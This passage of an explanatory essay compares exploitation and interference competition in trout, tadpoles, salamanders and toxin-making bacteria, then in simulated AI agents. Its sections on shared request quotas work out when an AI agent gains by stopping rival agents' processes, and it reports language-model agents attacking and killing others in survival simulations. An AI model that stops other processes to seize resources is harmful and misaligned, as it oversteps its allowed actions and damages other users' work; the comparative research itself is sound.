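The estimates also depend heavily on the model, since each tube gave only one growth rate. When the researchers assumed a low conversion efficiency, they could not find a sensible fit. The experiment makes it plausible that passive interference grows with density, but counting the remaining bacteria would have given much stronger evidence.

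### Trout in a stream

Crowding should affect active defence differently, because each additional rival is one more animal to chase. Kaspersson and colleagues made a prediction similar to Grant's for young trout and tested it in a small stream on the Swedish west coast. They expected large rivals to drive other trout away from good feeding places, causing some to die or leave. With many small rivals, they expected defence to take more effort than it was worth, so the trout would compete by exploitation instead and grow more slowly.

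In 2006 Kaspersson and colleagues divided part of the stream into nine sections, each 40 to 60 metres long. They removed the largest trout from three sections, removed the smallest from another three, and left three alone. Each removal took out about a third of the fish by weight. They tagged the medium-sized trout and caught them again in the autumn. Removing competitors had no detectable effect on the tagged trout's growth, condition, movement or survival.

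The next year they added fish instead, using twelve sections. They put a total of 118 large trout in four sections, 220 small trout in another four, and none in the rest. In each section that received fish, the added trout weighed about as much in total as the tagged ones. The tagged trout grew more slowly in the sections with added large trout, both by September and by the following April. The small trout had no detectable effect on their growth, and neither group made the tagged trout more likely to move away.

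Small animals generally need more food per gram than large ones, so if the added fish had harmed the tagged trout only by eating, small fish should have done at least as much harm as an equal weight of large ones. Kaspersson and colleagues therefore attribute the slower growth to interference, with large trout taking over the best feeding places. They did not observe this directly, and they note that large trout may also have eaten the small prey that the tagged trout preferred.

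The researchers give two possible reasons why the small fish did not have the predicted effect. Food may have been plentiful, which would also explain why removing fish had made no difference. The tagged trout may also have had an advantage because they already lived in the stream, while the added fish arrived about a month later. In earlier work on pairs of young trout, an intruder had to be 30% larger to overcome a resident's advantage. The large fish in this experiment were only 22% longer than the tagged ones, but the researchers suggest this was enough to overcome it.

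The "small" trout added in the test were about as long as the tagged ones, averaging 82.5 millimetres against 81.6. The experiment therefore shows what happens when residents face more rivals of their own size, but it does not test the prediction about many smaller ones. Nets also kept the added fish in place for only two days, so some may have left. The results do suggest that the size of a rival, and who was there first, can matter more than the number of rivals.

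### Separating the two mechanisms

The most direct way to separate exploitation from interference is to let animals eat each other's food without meeting. Strugariu and Martin (2023), in *Factor in Fear*, did this with tadpoles of the Mexican spadefoot toad. Some of these tadpoles develop into carnivores that eat shrimp and other tadpoles, and others into omnivores that eat algae and debris. Intermediate tadpoles do badly in crowded ponds.

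In one half of the experiment, an intermediate tadpole shared a tank with a carnivore or an omnivore for ten days. In the other half, each tadpole had its own tank and half of the pair's food. After an hour of feeding, the researchers moved each tadpole into its competitor's tank, where it could eat only what the other had left. The intermediates grew less than the carnivores when they shared a tank, but not when they only swapped tanks. With omnivores, sharing a tank made no significant difference.

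A second experiment suggests why. When the researchers put a carnivore into a tank with two intermediates, the intermediates spent less time feeding. An omnivore had a smaller effect. Strugariu and Martin think the intermediates were afraid of being eaten, so a carnivore can reduce a competitor's feeding without attacking it.

The swap doesn't isolate interference perfectly. Strugariu and Martin acknowledge that the tadpoles moved into water their competitors had been living in, so chemicals in it could still have affected them. The swap may also have weakened exploitation. A slow eater in its own tank had an hour alone with 15 shrimp, whereas a fast carnivore in a shared tank had access to all 30 from the start. Some of the difference between the two halves may come from faster depletion in the shared tanks.

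In the wild, researchers often have to infer the mechanism of competition from counts. Rosa, Salvidio and Costa (2023), in *Disentangling Exploitative and Interference Competition on Forest Dwelling Salamanders*, searched 26 plots in an Italian forest three times for two salamander species that eat similar prey. They reasoned that if the larger species used up the food, the smaller one should be scarcer where the larger was common. If the larger species interfered, the smaller one should live in the same places but stay hidden when the larger was active.

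A statistical model can estimate both effects from repeated counts because it separates the number of animals in a plot from the chance of seeing each one. Rosa and colleagues used the chance of seeing a salamander as a rough measure of its activity. They found that more activity by the larger species was associated with less activity by the smaller one, with no clear effect on the smaller species' numbers. They concluded that the salamanders compete by interference.

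This is much weaker evidence than the tadpole experiment. It is based on 96 sightings, and the 90% interval for the effect on activity is −7.66 to −0.09, which barely excludes zero. The two species also forage best in slightly different weather, which could make them active at different times without any interference. And the two signs do not match the two mechanisms neatly, because an aggressive species can drive another out of an area altogether, which would look like exploitation in this analysis.

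### Who arrives first

Interference can also affect which species survive. By the competitive exclusion principle, which Kang, Niu and Wang (2024) review in *Mechanisms promoting biodiversity in ecosystems*, two species that compete for a single resource can't both persist at steady numbers. Under pure exploitation, the species that can live on less wins, because it reduces the resource to a level at which the other starves. A species that is worse at exploiting the resource might survive if it is better at fighting.

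In 2002 the ecologist Priyanga Amarasekare showed with a mathematical model that interference doesn't let a weaker exploiter coexist with a stronger one if it has only drawbacks for the species that engage in it. The weaker exploiter can, however, exclude the stronger one if it starts with greater numbers, which ecologists call a priority effect.

An invented example shows why. Species A's population holds steady when the resource is at 10 units, and species B's holds steady at 15. Each population grows by 1% a week for every unit above its level and shrinks by 1% a week for every unit below it. Each member of B also lowers A's weekly growth rate by 0.1 percentage points.

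- **A is there first.** It keeps the resource at 10 units. A few newly arrived Bs are 5 units short and decline by 5% a week, and fighting would only add to their losses.
- **B is there first, with 100 members.** It keeps the resource at 15 units, on which a few newly arrived As would grow by 5% a week. Interference costs them 10%, so they decline.
- **B is there first, with only 20 members.** Interference now costs the As 2%. They grow by 3% a week and take over.

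B can keep A out only if it has more than 50 members when A arrives. If B instead gains from interference, for instance by eating As, and each A adds 0.1 percentage points to B's growth, a few Bs arriving among 100 As would grow by 5% a week. If B on its own never exceeds 20 members, A can also increase when it is rare, so neither species can eliminate the other. Amarasekare therefore predicted that species that interfere in ways that reduce their own growth, such as defending territories, should not coexist unless they also interfere in ways that increase it, such as predation.

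*Competition for food affects the strength of reproductive interference* (Cruz, 2025) combined experiments with a model of two species that compete for food and also disrupt each other's reproduction. Reproductive interference alone led to priority effects that favoured the weaker competitor for food. Competition for food weakened this interference, and when both occurred, the stronger competitor for food won unless it was extremely rare at the start. The model also predicted how the populations changed in a separate cage experiment.

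In a model by Wittmann and Fukami (2018), two species can coexist across a region even though priority effects let each exclude the other from individual patches. Resistance to interference has a disadvantage, so a species that becomes common evolves to be less resistant, and the rarer one can then take over some of its patches.

Amarasekare's result concerns interference between species. Interference within a species can have the opposite effect, because it holds back whichever species becomes common. *Intraspecific predator interference promotes biodiversity in ecosystems*, by Kang, Zhang and colleagues, presents a model in which this kind of interference allows several consumer species to live on one resource. Classical theory likewise requires that, for two species to coexist, each must limit itself more than it limits the other. It is unclear how often this condition holds in nature.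 *Predator interference and complexity–stability in food webs* cites a survey of 193 pairs of plant-eating insects in which, for about 60% of species, interference from other species was at least as strong as interference from their own.

### What density predicts

Crowding should increase accidental interference, because the number of pairs that can collide grows faster than the number of competitors. Five animals form 10 pairs and ten form 45. Deliberate defence should eventually decline with crowding, because an owner has to deal with each rival separately. Predicting the effect of crowding therefore requires knowing which kind of interference is involved and how much effort each additional rival takes. An AI agent that can stop every other process on a machine with a single command needs almost no extra effort per rival, so crowding may not discourage it as it would a dove or a trout.

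Each competitor also tends to get less as density rises, but that alone is not evidence of interference. If ten agents on a shared account each finish fewer tasks than five did, they may only be using up the quota faster. The tadpole experiment suggests a way to check. A tester could record one agent's requests and replay them while a second agent works alone, so that the quota drains as before but the agents can't interfere with each other. If the second agent does worse when the first is present than during the replay, interference is a likely cause. The check would be imperfect because a live agent might change its requests in response to what the other does.

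## Bacteria that poison their competitors: who gains from an attack

Many bacteria kill their competitors with toxins. Biologists can choose which strains compete and follow them for dozens of generations in a week, so they can measure how much of the gain from an attack goes to the attacker and how much to others. This is hard to measure in sunbirds or trout.

### The weapons and their cost

The best-studied toxins are colicins, proteins with which some strains of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* kill closely related bacteria. *The Weak Shall Inherit*, a paper on these toxins, explains that most colicins make holes in the victim's inner membrane, while others break down its DNA or RNA. The gene for each colicin lies close to a gene that makes the producer immune to it. But a cell cannot pump the toxin out, so it has to burst to release it, and dies. Usually only a small fraction of the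 cells burst, and the survivors of the same strain benefit.

Other bacteria use the type VI secretion system, a kind of poisoned needle that a cell builds inside itself and fires into a neighbour it is touching. The attacker survives and can fire again.

Booth (2026), in *Implications of proteome allocation constraints for understanding interbacterial antagonism*, estimates how much such weapons slow the growth of the bacteria that carry them. A cell can hold only so much protein, so protein that goes into weapons leaves less for growth. In *E. coli*, putting 1% of the cell's protein into something it doesn't need slows growth by about 2%. A single needle weapon takes up less than 0.1% of the protein, which should slow growth by no more than about 0.15%. Most laboratory experiments can't detect a difference that small. The harm colicins do to the bacteria that make them is harder to estimate,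 and some of the cells that burst might have died anyway.

### Rare attackers in liquid and in agar

In 1981 Chao and Levin let bacteria that produce the toxin colicin compete with sensitive *E. coli*, which colicin kills but which otherwise grow faster. In liquid, the producers had an advantage only if they made up more than about 2% of the bacteria. In soft agar, a jelly in which each cell grows into a separate colony, they had an advantage even when they started as one cell in a million.

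Chao and Levin attributed the difference to which bacteria get the food. In liquid, the bacteria mix at random, so killing some sensitive cells leaves more food for all the survivors, both producers and sensitive cells. In agar, the toxin clears a zone around the producers' colony, and the food in that zone stays within the colony's reach.

A simple calculation, which is not Chao and Levin's, shows why the liquid has a threshold. Let p be the producers' share of the population, and suppose the toxin kills sensitive cells at a rate of kp per hour. If sensitive cells otherwise grow faster by s per hour, the producers gain ground only when

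kp > s, or p > s/k

If s is 0.02 and k is 1, the threshold is 2%. The freed food does not appear in the condition because it speeds up both strains' growth equally. This is a priority effect like the one in Amarasekare's model.

Separating the strains doesn't always favour the attacker. *Droplet printing reveals the importance of micron-scale structure for bacterial ecology* notes that if each strain grows in its own large patch, the toxin may reach sensitive cells only along the borders between patches. A toxin producer does best when its victims are close by and it can reach the food freed by killing them.

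### Bystanders that gain from the killing

A strain that resists a toxin but doesn't make it can benefit from another strain's attack without the burden of producing the toxin. In 2002 Benjamin Kerr and three colleagues added such a strain to the competition. Resistance slows growth too, because the mutations that keep colicin out also impair nutrient uptake. Over 24 hours in liquid, the resistant strain went through 0.59 times as many doublings as the sensitive strain, but 1.91 times as many as the producers. The three strains therefore resemble rock, paper and scissors: producers kill sensitive cells, sensitive cells outgrow resistant ones, and resistant cells outgrow producers.

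Kerr and colleagues grew the strains in shaken flasks and on agar plates, and moved a sample to fresh food every day. They transferred bacteria between plates by pressing the old plate onto velvet and then pressing a fresh plate onto the same velvet, which kept the colonies in position. In a third treatment, they pressed each plate several times at different angles, which mixed the strains.

After a week, or about 66 generations, the undisturbed plates still held all three strains, in patches that moved across the surface as the strains displaced one another. In the flasks and on the mixed plates, only the resistant strain was still detectable. In the team's computer model of a mixed habitat, the producers first wiped out the sensitive cells and then lost to the resistant ones. The mixed plates behaved much like the flasks, so mixing, rather than the liquid, seems to explain the loss of the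 other two strains. The researchers stopped after a week because new resistant mutants were arising from the sensitive strain, so the experiment can't show how long all three would have lasted.

Bystanders can gain on an undisturbed surface too. Gerardin, Springer and Kishony (2016), in *A competitive trade-off limits the selective advantage of increased antibiotic production*, spread the same three kinds of *E. coli* on agar, with equal numbers of producers and resistant cells, and compared how much those two strains grew. Each producer colony cleared a zone with a radius of about 0.9 millimetres, and resistant colonies inside these zones grew larger than those outside. The producers outgrew the resistant strain only when sensitive cells were common and producers were rare, because with more producers, more resistant colonies happened to lie near a producer.

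Gerardin and colleagues then varied the amount of toxin by adding a drug that damages DNA, which switches on the colicin genes. The producers' lead over the resistant strain was greatest at an intermediate amount. Above that amount, the lead shrank because larger zones took in more resistant colonies and freed more food for each. The burden of making the toxin doesn't explain the smaller lead, because the producer colonies kept growing larger as they made more of it. A stronger attack can therefore help the attacker while making it fall behind a bystander. Gerardin and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason many wild bacteria make far less antibiotic than they could.

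*Community composition and the environment modulate the population dynamics* (Robitaille, Simmons and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar pattern with the needle weapon in mice. The researchers fed mice equal numbers of two strains of *Bacteroides fragilis*, a human gut bacterium. One strain could fire the weapon, and the other couldn't but was immune to it. After about six months the armed strain averaged only 12% of their combined population, although the weapon hadn't put it at a disadvantage in laboratory cultures. When the researchers added a sensitive strain, the armed strain increased for about a week while it killed the sensitive cells, then declined to an average of 24%. The armed strain partly recovered in a few mice from the first experiment, and the researchers couldn't explain why.

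Their results suggest that the weapon does its owner more good than harm only while there are victims. Among 387 genomes of *B. fragilis*, 99 lacked some or all of the weapon's genes, and the family tree suggested 18 separate losses. But a study of bacteria from wild mice, *The type VI secretion system governs strain maintenance*, found that a related species could still colonise the gut without its weapon, though it did worse in the long run. The wild community contained other species that the weapon could harm, and a continuing supply of victims may explain the difference.

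### The shared quota with N agents

The invented example of two agents sharing a quota can be extended to show how bystanders affect the decision to attack. The account still allows 60 requests a minute, and each job still needs 3,600. If N agents share the quota equally, each job takes 60N minutes. If one agent stops another at the start, the remaining N − 1 jobs take 60(N − 1) minutes each, so every survivor, including the attacker, saves an hour regardless of N.

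Only the attacker pays for this. Suppose the attack takes *a* minutes, during which the attacker sends no requests and the others use the whole quota. The bystanders finish after 60(N − 1) minutes, and the attacker finishes a/(N − 1) minutes after them. Let q again be the chance that the attacker loses its own run, and L the delay if it does. The average savings in minutes are then

attacker: (1 − q)(60 − a/(N − 1)) − qL

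each bystander: at least 60

The table ignores the time and risk of the attack and shows what happens to the freed quota.

| Agents at the start | Job length with no attack (minutes) | Job length after one agent is stopped (minutes) | Extra requests a minute for each survivor | Attacker's share of the freed quota |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 120 | 60 | 30 | All |
| 3 | 180 | 120 | 10 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 300 | 240 | 3 | 1/4 |
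| 10 | 600 | 540 | 0.67 | 1/9 |

Whether crowding weakens the incentive to attack depends on the agent's goal. An agent with a fixed job saves an hour whether it has one rival or nine, because with more rivals each survivor gets a smaller part of the freed quota but uses it for longer. An agent whose work never ends, such as one that monitors prices, gains only the extra requests, which fall from 30 a minute with one rival to less than one a minute with nine. An agent that wants to finish before the others falls slightly behind the bystanders if it attacks.

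Even when an attack is worthwhile, an agent may do better to let another agent make it. Suppose several agents would benefit if one particular process stopped. Any agent that attacks it has a 5% chance of losing its own run, which would delay it by ten hours. Leaving aside the time the attack takes, the attacker's expected loss is 0.05 × (60 + 600), or 33 minutes. That is less than the hour the attack saves, so an agent should attack if no other agent can.

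If others might attack, an agent does equally well by attacking or waiting when there is a 33/60, or 55%, chance that nobody else will attack. With two possible attackers, this happens when each attacks with a probability of 45%, which leaves a 30% chance that neither does. With ten, each attacks with a probability of about 6%, and the chance that none does rises to 51%. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. It can protect a potential victim, but only if the agents take one another's choices into account.

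If the attacker can stop all its rivals with one command, no bystanders are left to benefit. Bystanders also benefit less if the attacker can keep what it frees. A shared quota is like Chao and Levin's liquid, because everyone on the account can use the unused requests. Memory on a machine that only two agents use is more like the agar, because no third agent can take the memory when one stops the other.

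### Detecting a competitor

An attack is wasted if no competitor is nearby. In 2013 Daniel Cornforth and Kevin Foster proposed that bacteria recognise competition by the harm it does, an idea they called competition sensing. Bacteria have stress responses, which switch on sets of genes when conditions in or around the cell become harmful. Cornforth and Foster argued that some of these responses evolved partly to detect competitors. A shortage of nutrients can indicate exploitation, and damage to the cell can indicate interference.

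They predicted that bacteria should counter-attack in response to nutrient shortage and cell damage, but not in response to heat or excess salt, which competitors seldom cause. *Plastic responses to competition* recounts that they supported this by surveying the pathways that control toxin production. Responses to nutrient shortage and cell damage often increased production, while responses to heat and osmotic stress rarely did.

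Lories, Roberfroid and colleagues (2020), in *Biofilm Bacteria Use Stress Responses to Detect and Respond to Competitors*, tested how cells react when they meet a competitor, which the survey does not show. They grew two strains of *Salmonella* together with *E. coli* in a biofilm, a dense layer of bacteria on a surface. Each strain's numbers were 29% to 89% lower than when it grew alone. One of the *Salmonella* strains switched on genes for making the sticky material of the biofilm, invading the host's gut lining and tolerating antibiotics. These changes depended on stress responses, and they disappeared when the researchers disabled a competitor's needle weapon. The experiment is good evidence that bacteria detect interference through the damage it does, but it provides less evidence about counter-attack, since most of the responses concerned defence and invasion of the host.

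In *The Evolution of Mass Cell Suicide in Bacterial Warfare*, Granato and Foster (2020) exposed *E. coli* to a DNA-damaging colicin from another strain. About 85% of the cells counter-attacked by bursting and releasing their own toxin. In *Bacteria use collective behavior to generate diverse combat strategies*, Mavridou, Gonzalez and colleagues saw both pre-emptive and responsive attacks in *E. coli* colonies, and the strength of each varied widely between strains.

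A cell that responds to damage can be triggered by something other than an attack. Gerardin and colleagues, for example, switched on colicin production with a drug they added themselves. *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* fires its needles only after something has disturbed its membrane, but the antibiotic polymyxin B can also trigger it, as can the tubes through which other bacteria pass on DNA. An AI agent can similarly mistake an accidental disruption of its work for hostility.

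### Attack first, attack constantly or retaliate

*The evolution of strategy in bacterial warfare via the regulation of bacteriocins* (Niehus, Oliveira and colleagues, 2021) uses a mathematical model to compare rules for when to attack. Two strains share a pool of nutrients for 24 hours, and each divides its energy between growth and toxin. The surviving cells then spread to new patches. A strain's success depends on how many cells it produces, so a strain that defeats its rival but produces few cells may still lose to peaceful strains elsewhere.

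In the model, strains that produce toxin at a constant rate gain most from attacking when the supply of nutrients is intermediate. Much the same was true of defence for the sunbirds, though partly for a different reason. A strain with very few nutrients can't make enough toxin to matter, and one with plenty does better by growing faster than its rival.

The other strains change their toxin production when nutrients run low, when their own numbers grow, or when they detect a rival's toxin. The best version of each rule could displace every constant attacker, because it saved energy by making less toxin when toxin was of little use. Retaliating against a rival's toxin worked best overall, mainly because retaliators could stop once the rival was nearly dead and put the energy into growth. When Niehus and colleagues cut the contests to six hours, the retaliators had no time to benefit from stopping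 and lost their advantage.

When only retaliators competed, they evolved to put 1% of their energy into toxin at the start and 73% after an attack. Neither side provoked the other, so both grew well. This peace depended on everyone following the same kind of rule. In tournaments that included the other rules, retaliators still won, but typically by attacking hard until the opponent was close to elimination.

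Smith, Brodmann and colleagues (2020), in *The evolution of tit-for-tat in bacteria via the type VI secretion system*, found less support for mild retaliation. They simulated cells that fight with needles at close range. Some fired constantly in random directions, and others fired back once for each hit, from the spot where it landed. The random attackers usually won if they fired at a suitable rate, because a retaliator always takes a hit before it fires.

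Retaliators that fired twice for each hit they took beat random attackers at every firing rate and density tested. Most of this advantage came from better aim, because being hit shows a cell where its attacker is, while random shots mostly miss. Avoiding needless shots mattered less. But when a single hit could kill, firing back twice was no better than firing back once. The same applies to AI agents, which can't retaliate once a rival has stopped them.

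Smith and colleagues then filmed *P. aeruginosa* next to *Vibrio cholerae*, the cholera bacterium, which fires at random. Within five minutes, *P. aeruginosa* fired back one to six times from the same place, with a median of two. *V. cholerae* never fired twice from the same place in that time. This matches the model's prediction but doesn't show that repeated firing evolved for the reason proposed in the model.

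A retaliating strain doesn't fire at an unarmed strain, but carrying the weapon still slows its growth, so the unarmed strain outgrows it. In some of Smith and colleagues' simulations, this produced another version of rock, paper and scissors, in which random attackers beat unarmed strains, strong retaliators beat random attackers, and unarmed strains beat strong retaliators.

A strain can also benefit from provoking retaliation. In *Costs and benefits of provocation in bacterial warfare*, Gonzalez, Sabnis and colleagues combined a model with experiments on *E. coli* whose colicins provoke other strains into releasing theirs. Against a single opponent, provocation usually did the provoker more harm than good because it brought a heavier attack in return. With at least two armed opponents, the provoker could benefit because the opponents' toxins killed each other's cells as well. It gained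 most if it was resistant to those toxins or out of their reach.

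## Simulated agents that can gather or attack

Since 2017, AI researchers have built several simulated worlds in which agents can either gather a resource or attack each other. In a simulation, a researcher can vary the food supply by changing a single number and can count every meal and every attack. Field biologists can rarely change the food supply alone, and they are likely to miss some of the interference.

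### The Gathering game

The first detailed example is Gathering, a game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the AI company DeepMind. Two agents move around a grid and collect apples, each worth one point. A collected apple grows back after a fixed time. Each agent can also fire a beam straight ahead. Two hits remove the other agent from the game for a while but earn the shooter no points.

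Leibo and colleagues' game separates exploitation from interference unusually well, though they don't use these ecological terms. Eating apples is exploitation because it harms the other agent only by leaving fewer apples. Firing the beam is interference because it keeps the other agent from apples that are still there. The separation isn't perfect, since two agents heading for the same apple can also waste each other's time, which is passive interference.

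The agents learned to play by trial and error, using a method called deep Q-learning. Each had a small neural network that took in an image of the nearby squares and estimated, for each of eight actions, how many points the agent would go on to earn after taking it. The agent usually chose the action with the highest estimate and sometimes acted at random to gain experience. The learning program then moved the estimate for the chosen action towards

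points just earned + γ × (highest estimate for the next step)

The number γ, normally 0.99, makes later points count for less. An apple 50 steps away counts for about 0.6 of an apple now, and would count for only 0.005 if γ were 0.9. Each agent treated the other as part of its surroundings and did not reason about how the other was learning.

Leibo and colleagues varied how long apples took to grow back and how long a hit agent stayed out of the game. They measured aggression by how often the agents fired, relative to the time both were in play. After 40 million steps of training, agents fired more often when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time.

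A longer removal time, which Leibo and colleagues call a higher cost of conflict, led to more fighting. This cost falls on the agent that is hit, while the shooter gets more time alone with the apples.

A simple calculation, not from the study, shows how the incentive to attack depends on the supply of apples. Suppose an agent can pick at most 10 apples in 100 steps, an attack takes 10 steps during which the attacker picks nothing, and a successful attack removes the rival for 25 steps.

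| Apples grown per 100 steps | Picked by each agent when sharing | Picked by one agent alone | Gain from 25 steps alone | Loss from 10 steps of attacking | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 5 | 10 | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 16 | 8 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.3 |
| 20 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

When apples are plentiful, an agent gains nothing by removing its rival because it can't pick them all itself. Leibo and colleagues give the same reason for why even their most patient agents didn't learn to attack when apples were very abundant. If an attack removed the rival for 100 steps instead of 25, it would also benefit the attacker at a supply of 16.

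The net gain from attacking is largest at an intermediate supply of apples, but it stays positive however scarce they are. The attacker loses only the apples it would otherwise have picked, which are very few when apples are scarce. A sunbird can starve because chasing uses up energy, but an agent in Gathering can't starve. The game can therefore show why aggression stops when food is plentiful, but not why it might stop when food is extremely scarce.

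The agents' design also affected how aggressive they were. Agents that gave more weight to later points were more aggressive, because an attack gains points only after a delay. Agents that learned from a larger store of past experience were less aggressive. Leibo and colleagues think the extra experience helped agents dodge the beam more than it helped them aim it.

Agents with larger networks were also more aggressive. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and the smaller networks may not have had the capacity for it. In a second game, Wolfpack, two agents earned more by catching prey together than alone. Cooperation was the harder skill there, and agents with larger networks cooperated more, so these results don't show that more capable agents are generally more hostile.

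Leibo and colleagues also matched aggressive agents against peaceful ones. In most of the settings that posed a dilemma, each agent did better by being aggressive whatever the other did, although two peaceful agents earned more than two aggressive ones. The Hawk-Dove game has the same structure when the value of the prize exceeds the harm from an injury. Two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples, while a peaceful agent facing an aggressive one had none.

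### When attacks preserve the resource

In Gathering, apples always grow back. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation* (Perolat, Beattie and colleagues, 2017), published later that year, describes a game in which agents can destroy the supply. An empty spot has a 10% chance per step of growing an apple if there are more than four apples nearby, a 1% chance if there are one or two, and no chance if there are none, so a patch that the agents strip bare stays bare until the game restarts. A hit from the beam removes an agent for 25 steps.

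At first the agents wandered at random and apples stayed plentiful. They found no benefit in the beam and soon stopped using it. After about 900 games they harvested so well that they stripped the map of apples. At the worst point they collected less than half as many as they had at random. After about 1,500 games they began to shoot each other, first when apples were very scarce and later when there were more. The harvest then recovered to slightly above its original level.

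The attacks helped because they reduced the number of agents harvesting at a time. When Perolat and colleagues disabled the beam, agents often used up the apples before the game ended. So interference can protect a resource from exploitation, even though each agent learns only to increase its own harvest.

Removing one agent leaves more apples for all the others, much as stopping one agent frees part of a shared quota for everyone on the account. An attacker can keep more of the benefit by holding a territory. When only one of twelve agents could fire, it learned to keep the others out of a small area, where it harvested sustainably and collected more than they did. The others stripped most of the rest of the map.

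Perolat and colleagues then let every agent fire and added walls that divided the map into regions. The harvest became more unequal when each region had a single entrance and was therefore easier to defend. The first agent to learn to keep others out could take most of the apples for a long time. With more entrances or no walls, learning first gave no such advantage. This fits the idea of economic defendability.

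The agents fought more than was good for the group. Late in training, an agent always collected more by using the beam, no matter how many others used it. But the average harvest was highest when seven agents did not use it.

Both 2017 studies used technology that is now outdated. Their agents learned only from playing the game, and needed hundreds or thousands of games to discover that attacking was beneficial. An agent built on a language model has already learned from a large amount of human writing, including plenty about fighting over food, so it can attack on its first turn. Its choice may also depend on how the researchers describe the situation.

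### Language models in survival simulations

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) put language-model agents on a 30-by-30 grid with scattered energy sources. They gave the agents no goal. Moving uses two units of energy and staying put uses one. An agent that runs out of energy dies. Agents can reproduce, send messages, share energy, or kill a neighbour and take its energy.

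In a world with energy sources and up to 60 agents, GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents also attacked, but GPT-4.1-mini agents did not. In the harshest test, Masumori and Ikegami placed two agents side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy sources.

GPT-4o attacked in 83% of these trials, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 50%. The other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83% of trials. All the rates are multiples of one sixth, which suggests about six trials per model, so the percentages are imprecise. Masumori and Ikegami conclude that larger models are more aggressive, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 were among the models that never attacked, and neither is a small model.

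These attacks also differ from those in Gathering because the attacker takes its victim's energy, so killing a neighbour feeds the attacker as well as removing a competitor. In the two-agent trials there was nothing else to eat, so the attacks resemble cannibalism more than the defence of a resource. An agent with 20 units of energy can stay put for about 20 steps, and killing its neighbour roughly doubles that.

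None of the 2026 simulations discussed below repeats this two-agent trial. *OpenSocialJax* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026) is the most similar to the 2017 games. It tested eight recent models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5. In its orchard game, as in Perolat and colleagues', apples grow back only near other apples. Five agents play five rounds on the same map and carry short notes from one round to the next. A "zap" sends an agent back to a starting point and stops it from acting for 12 steps. The shooter gains no points and takes nothing from the victim.

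Every team used up its apples before the end of every round. Teams of Claude Opus 5.5 agents made them last longest, but from the third round almost all of these agents concluded that holding back wouldn't help them, because others would take the apples. When one Claude agent played with four other models, it stopped leaving apples to regrow, and the orchard died as fast as it did for the weaker teams. This is an exploitation problem, and it arose even though the agents could also interfere with each other.

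The agents used the zap. In a published example from a team of GPT-6 Sol agents, one agent had fired at a rival by step 10 of the first round. By step 40, other agents had sent it back to a starting point three times.

But zapping didn't save the orchard, whereas the beam in the 2017 game did. One Claude agent noted that zapping the worst offender "once or twice did not stop it". A zap lasts about half as long as a removal in the 2017 game, and the agents had five rounds to learn from rather than thousands. Either difference could explain the result, but Guo and colleagues didn't test them.

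### Does aggression peak at intermediate scarcity?

The animal studies suggested that fighting should be most common when there is enough for some competitors but not for all. *The Yerkes-Dodson Curve for AI Agents* (Pasichnyk, 2026) is the most direct test of this with language models. Sixteen agents, all run by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, gathered food on a small grid for up to 60 turns. Each turn, every agent used up a fixed amount of food, called upkeep, and died if it ran out. Pasichnyk kept the food supply constant and varied the upkeep.

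Eight food sources each produced three units a turn, or 24 in all. The table's second column shows this total divided by the upkeep, which is the largest number of agents the food could support in the long run.

| Upkeep | Agents the food could support | Attacks | Attacks as a share of all actions | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 76 | 11.7% | 3 |
| 2 (second run) | 12 | 85 | 11.5% | 4 |
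| 4 | 6 | 63 | 11.7% | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 61 | 14.6% | 2 |
| 6 | 4 | 39 | 12.7% | 1 |
| 7 | 3 | 19 | 9.5% | 1 |

The number of attacks falls steadily as food gets scarcer, but mainly because the agents die sooner and take fewer actions. The share of actions that are attacks is a better measure. It rises and then falls, but the peak is small. Chance could easily produce the difference between 11.7% and 14.6%, even if every action were independent of the others. Each figure comes from a single run, except at the lowest upkeep.

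The experiment also tested only intermediate levels of scarcity. There wasn't enough food for all sixteen agents even at the lowest upkeep, and there was enough for three even at the highest. Fighting should be common in this range according to the prediction, and it was common in the six runs. The experiment didn't test whether fighting stops at either extreme.

An earlier series of runs, with another version of the game, tested both milder and harsher conditions. Attacks rose from 6 to 16 to 22 as upkeep rose from zero to two with the same number of food sources. They reached 35 at an upkeep of three, then dropped to 10 or fewer at higher levels. This pattern resembles the predicted curve, but Pasichnyk also removed food sources as upkeep rose above two, and at the highest levels the agents died within a few turns. Results also varied widely between runs. Two trial runs with an upkeep of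 two and the same number of food sources had 58 and 10 attacks.

In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents search for food, leave written notes for one another and can take energy from their neighbours. A separate language model rated their behaviour from the logs. Contrary to the prediction, its scores for aggression and territorial behaviour were higher when food was abundant than in the other conditions. One possible reason is that well-fed agents live longer and so meet more often. The agents may also have been testing what they could do. In one exchange, an agent took energy from a neighbour twice and announced that it was "observing results". The neighbour took energy back in self-defence, and the first agent then moved away to avoid conflict.

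The simulations give fairly good support to only half of the prediction. In Gathering, learning agents stop attacking when there is plenty for everyone, although *TerraLingua* suggests that language-model agents may not. The other half, that fighting also declines when food is extremely scarce, remains largely untested. GPT-4o attacked most when no food was available, but in that simulation the victim itself served as food.

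### What the designers supplied

All these agents could attack because the designers had written an attack into the rules, but the agents in the 2017 games still had to discover its use. They started with no information about what the beam was for and kept using it only if it led to more apples. A language model, however, reads a description of the attack before it acts. Masumori and Ikegami told agents in the prompt that they could "attack and kill" others to get their energy, and the reply form had a line for naming a target on every turn, so an agent that attacked hadn't discovered interference for itself.

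Masumori and Ikegami checked whether the wording mattered. Replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or "attack" gave similar results. But every version still offered attacking as an option, so the check can't show whether agents would have come up with it on their own.

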